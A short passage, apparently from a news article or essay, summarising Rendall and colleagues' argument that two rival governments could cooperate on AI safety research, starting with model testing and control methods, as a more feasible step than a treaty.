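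Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. Whoever built the most advanced system would have a better chance of controlling it. The research would also be easier to start than a treaty, because neither side would have to stop anything or open its data centres. The two governments could start with methods for testing and controlling models, which are less likely than new training techniques to help a rival catch up.
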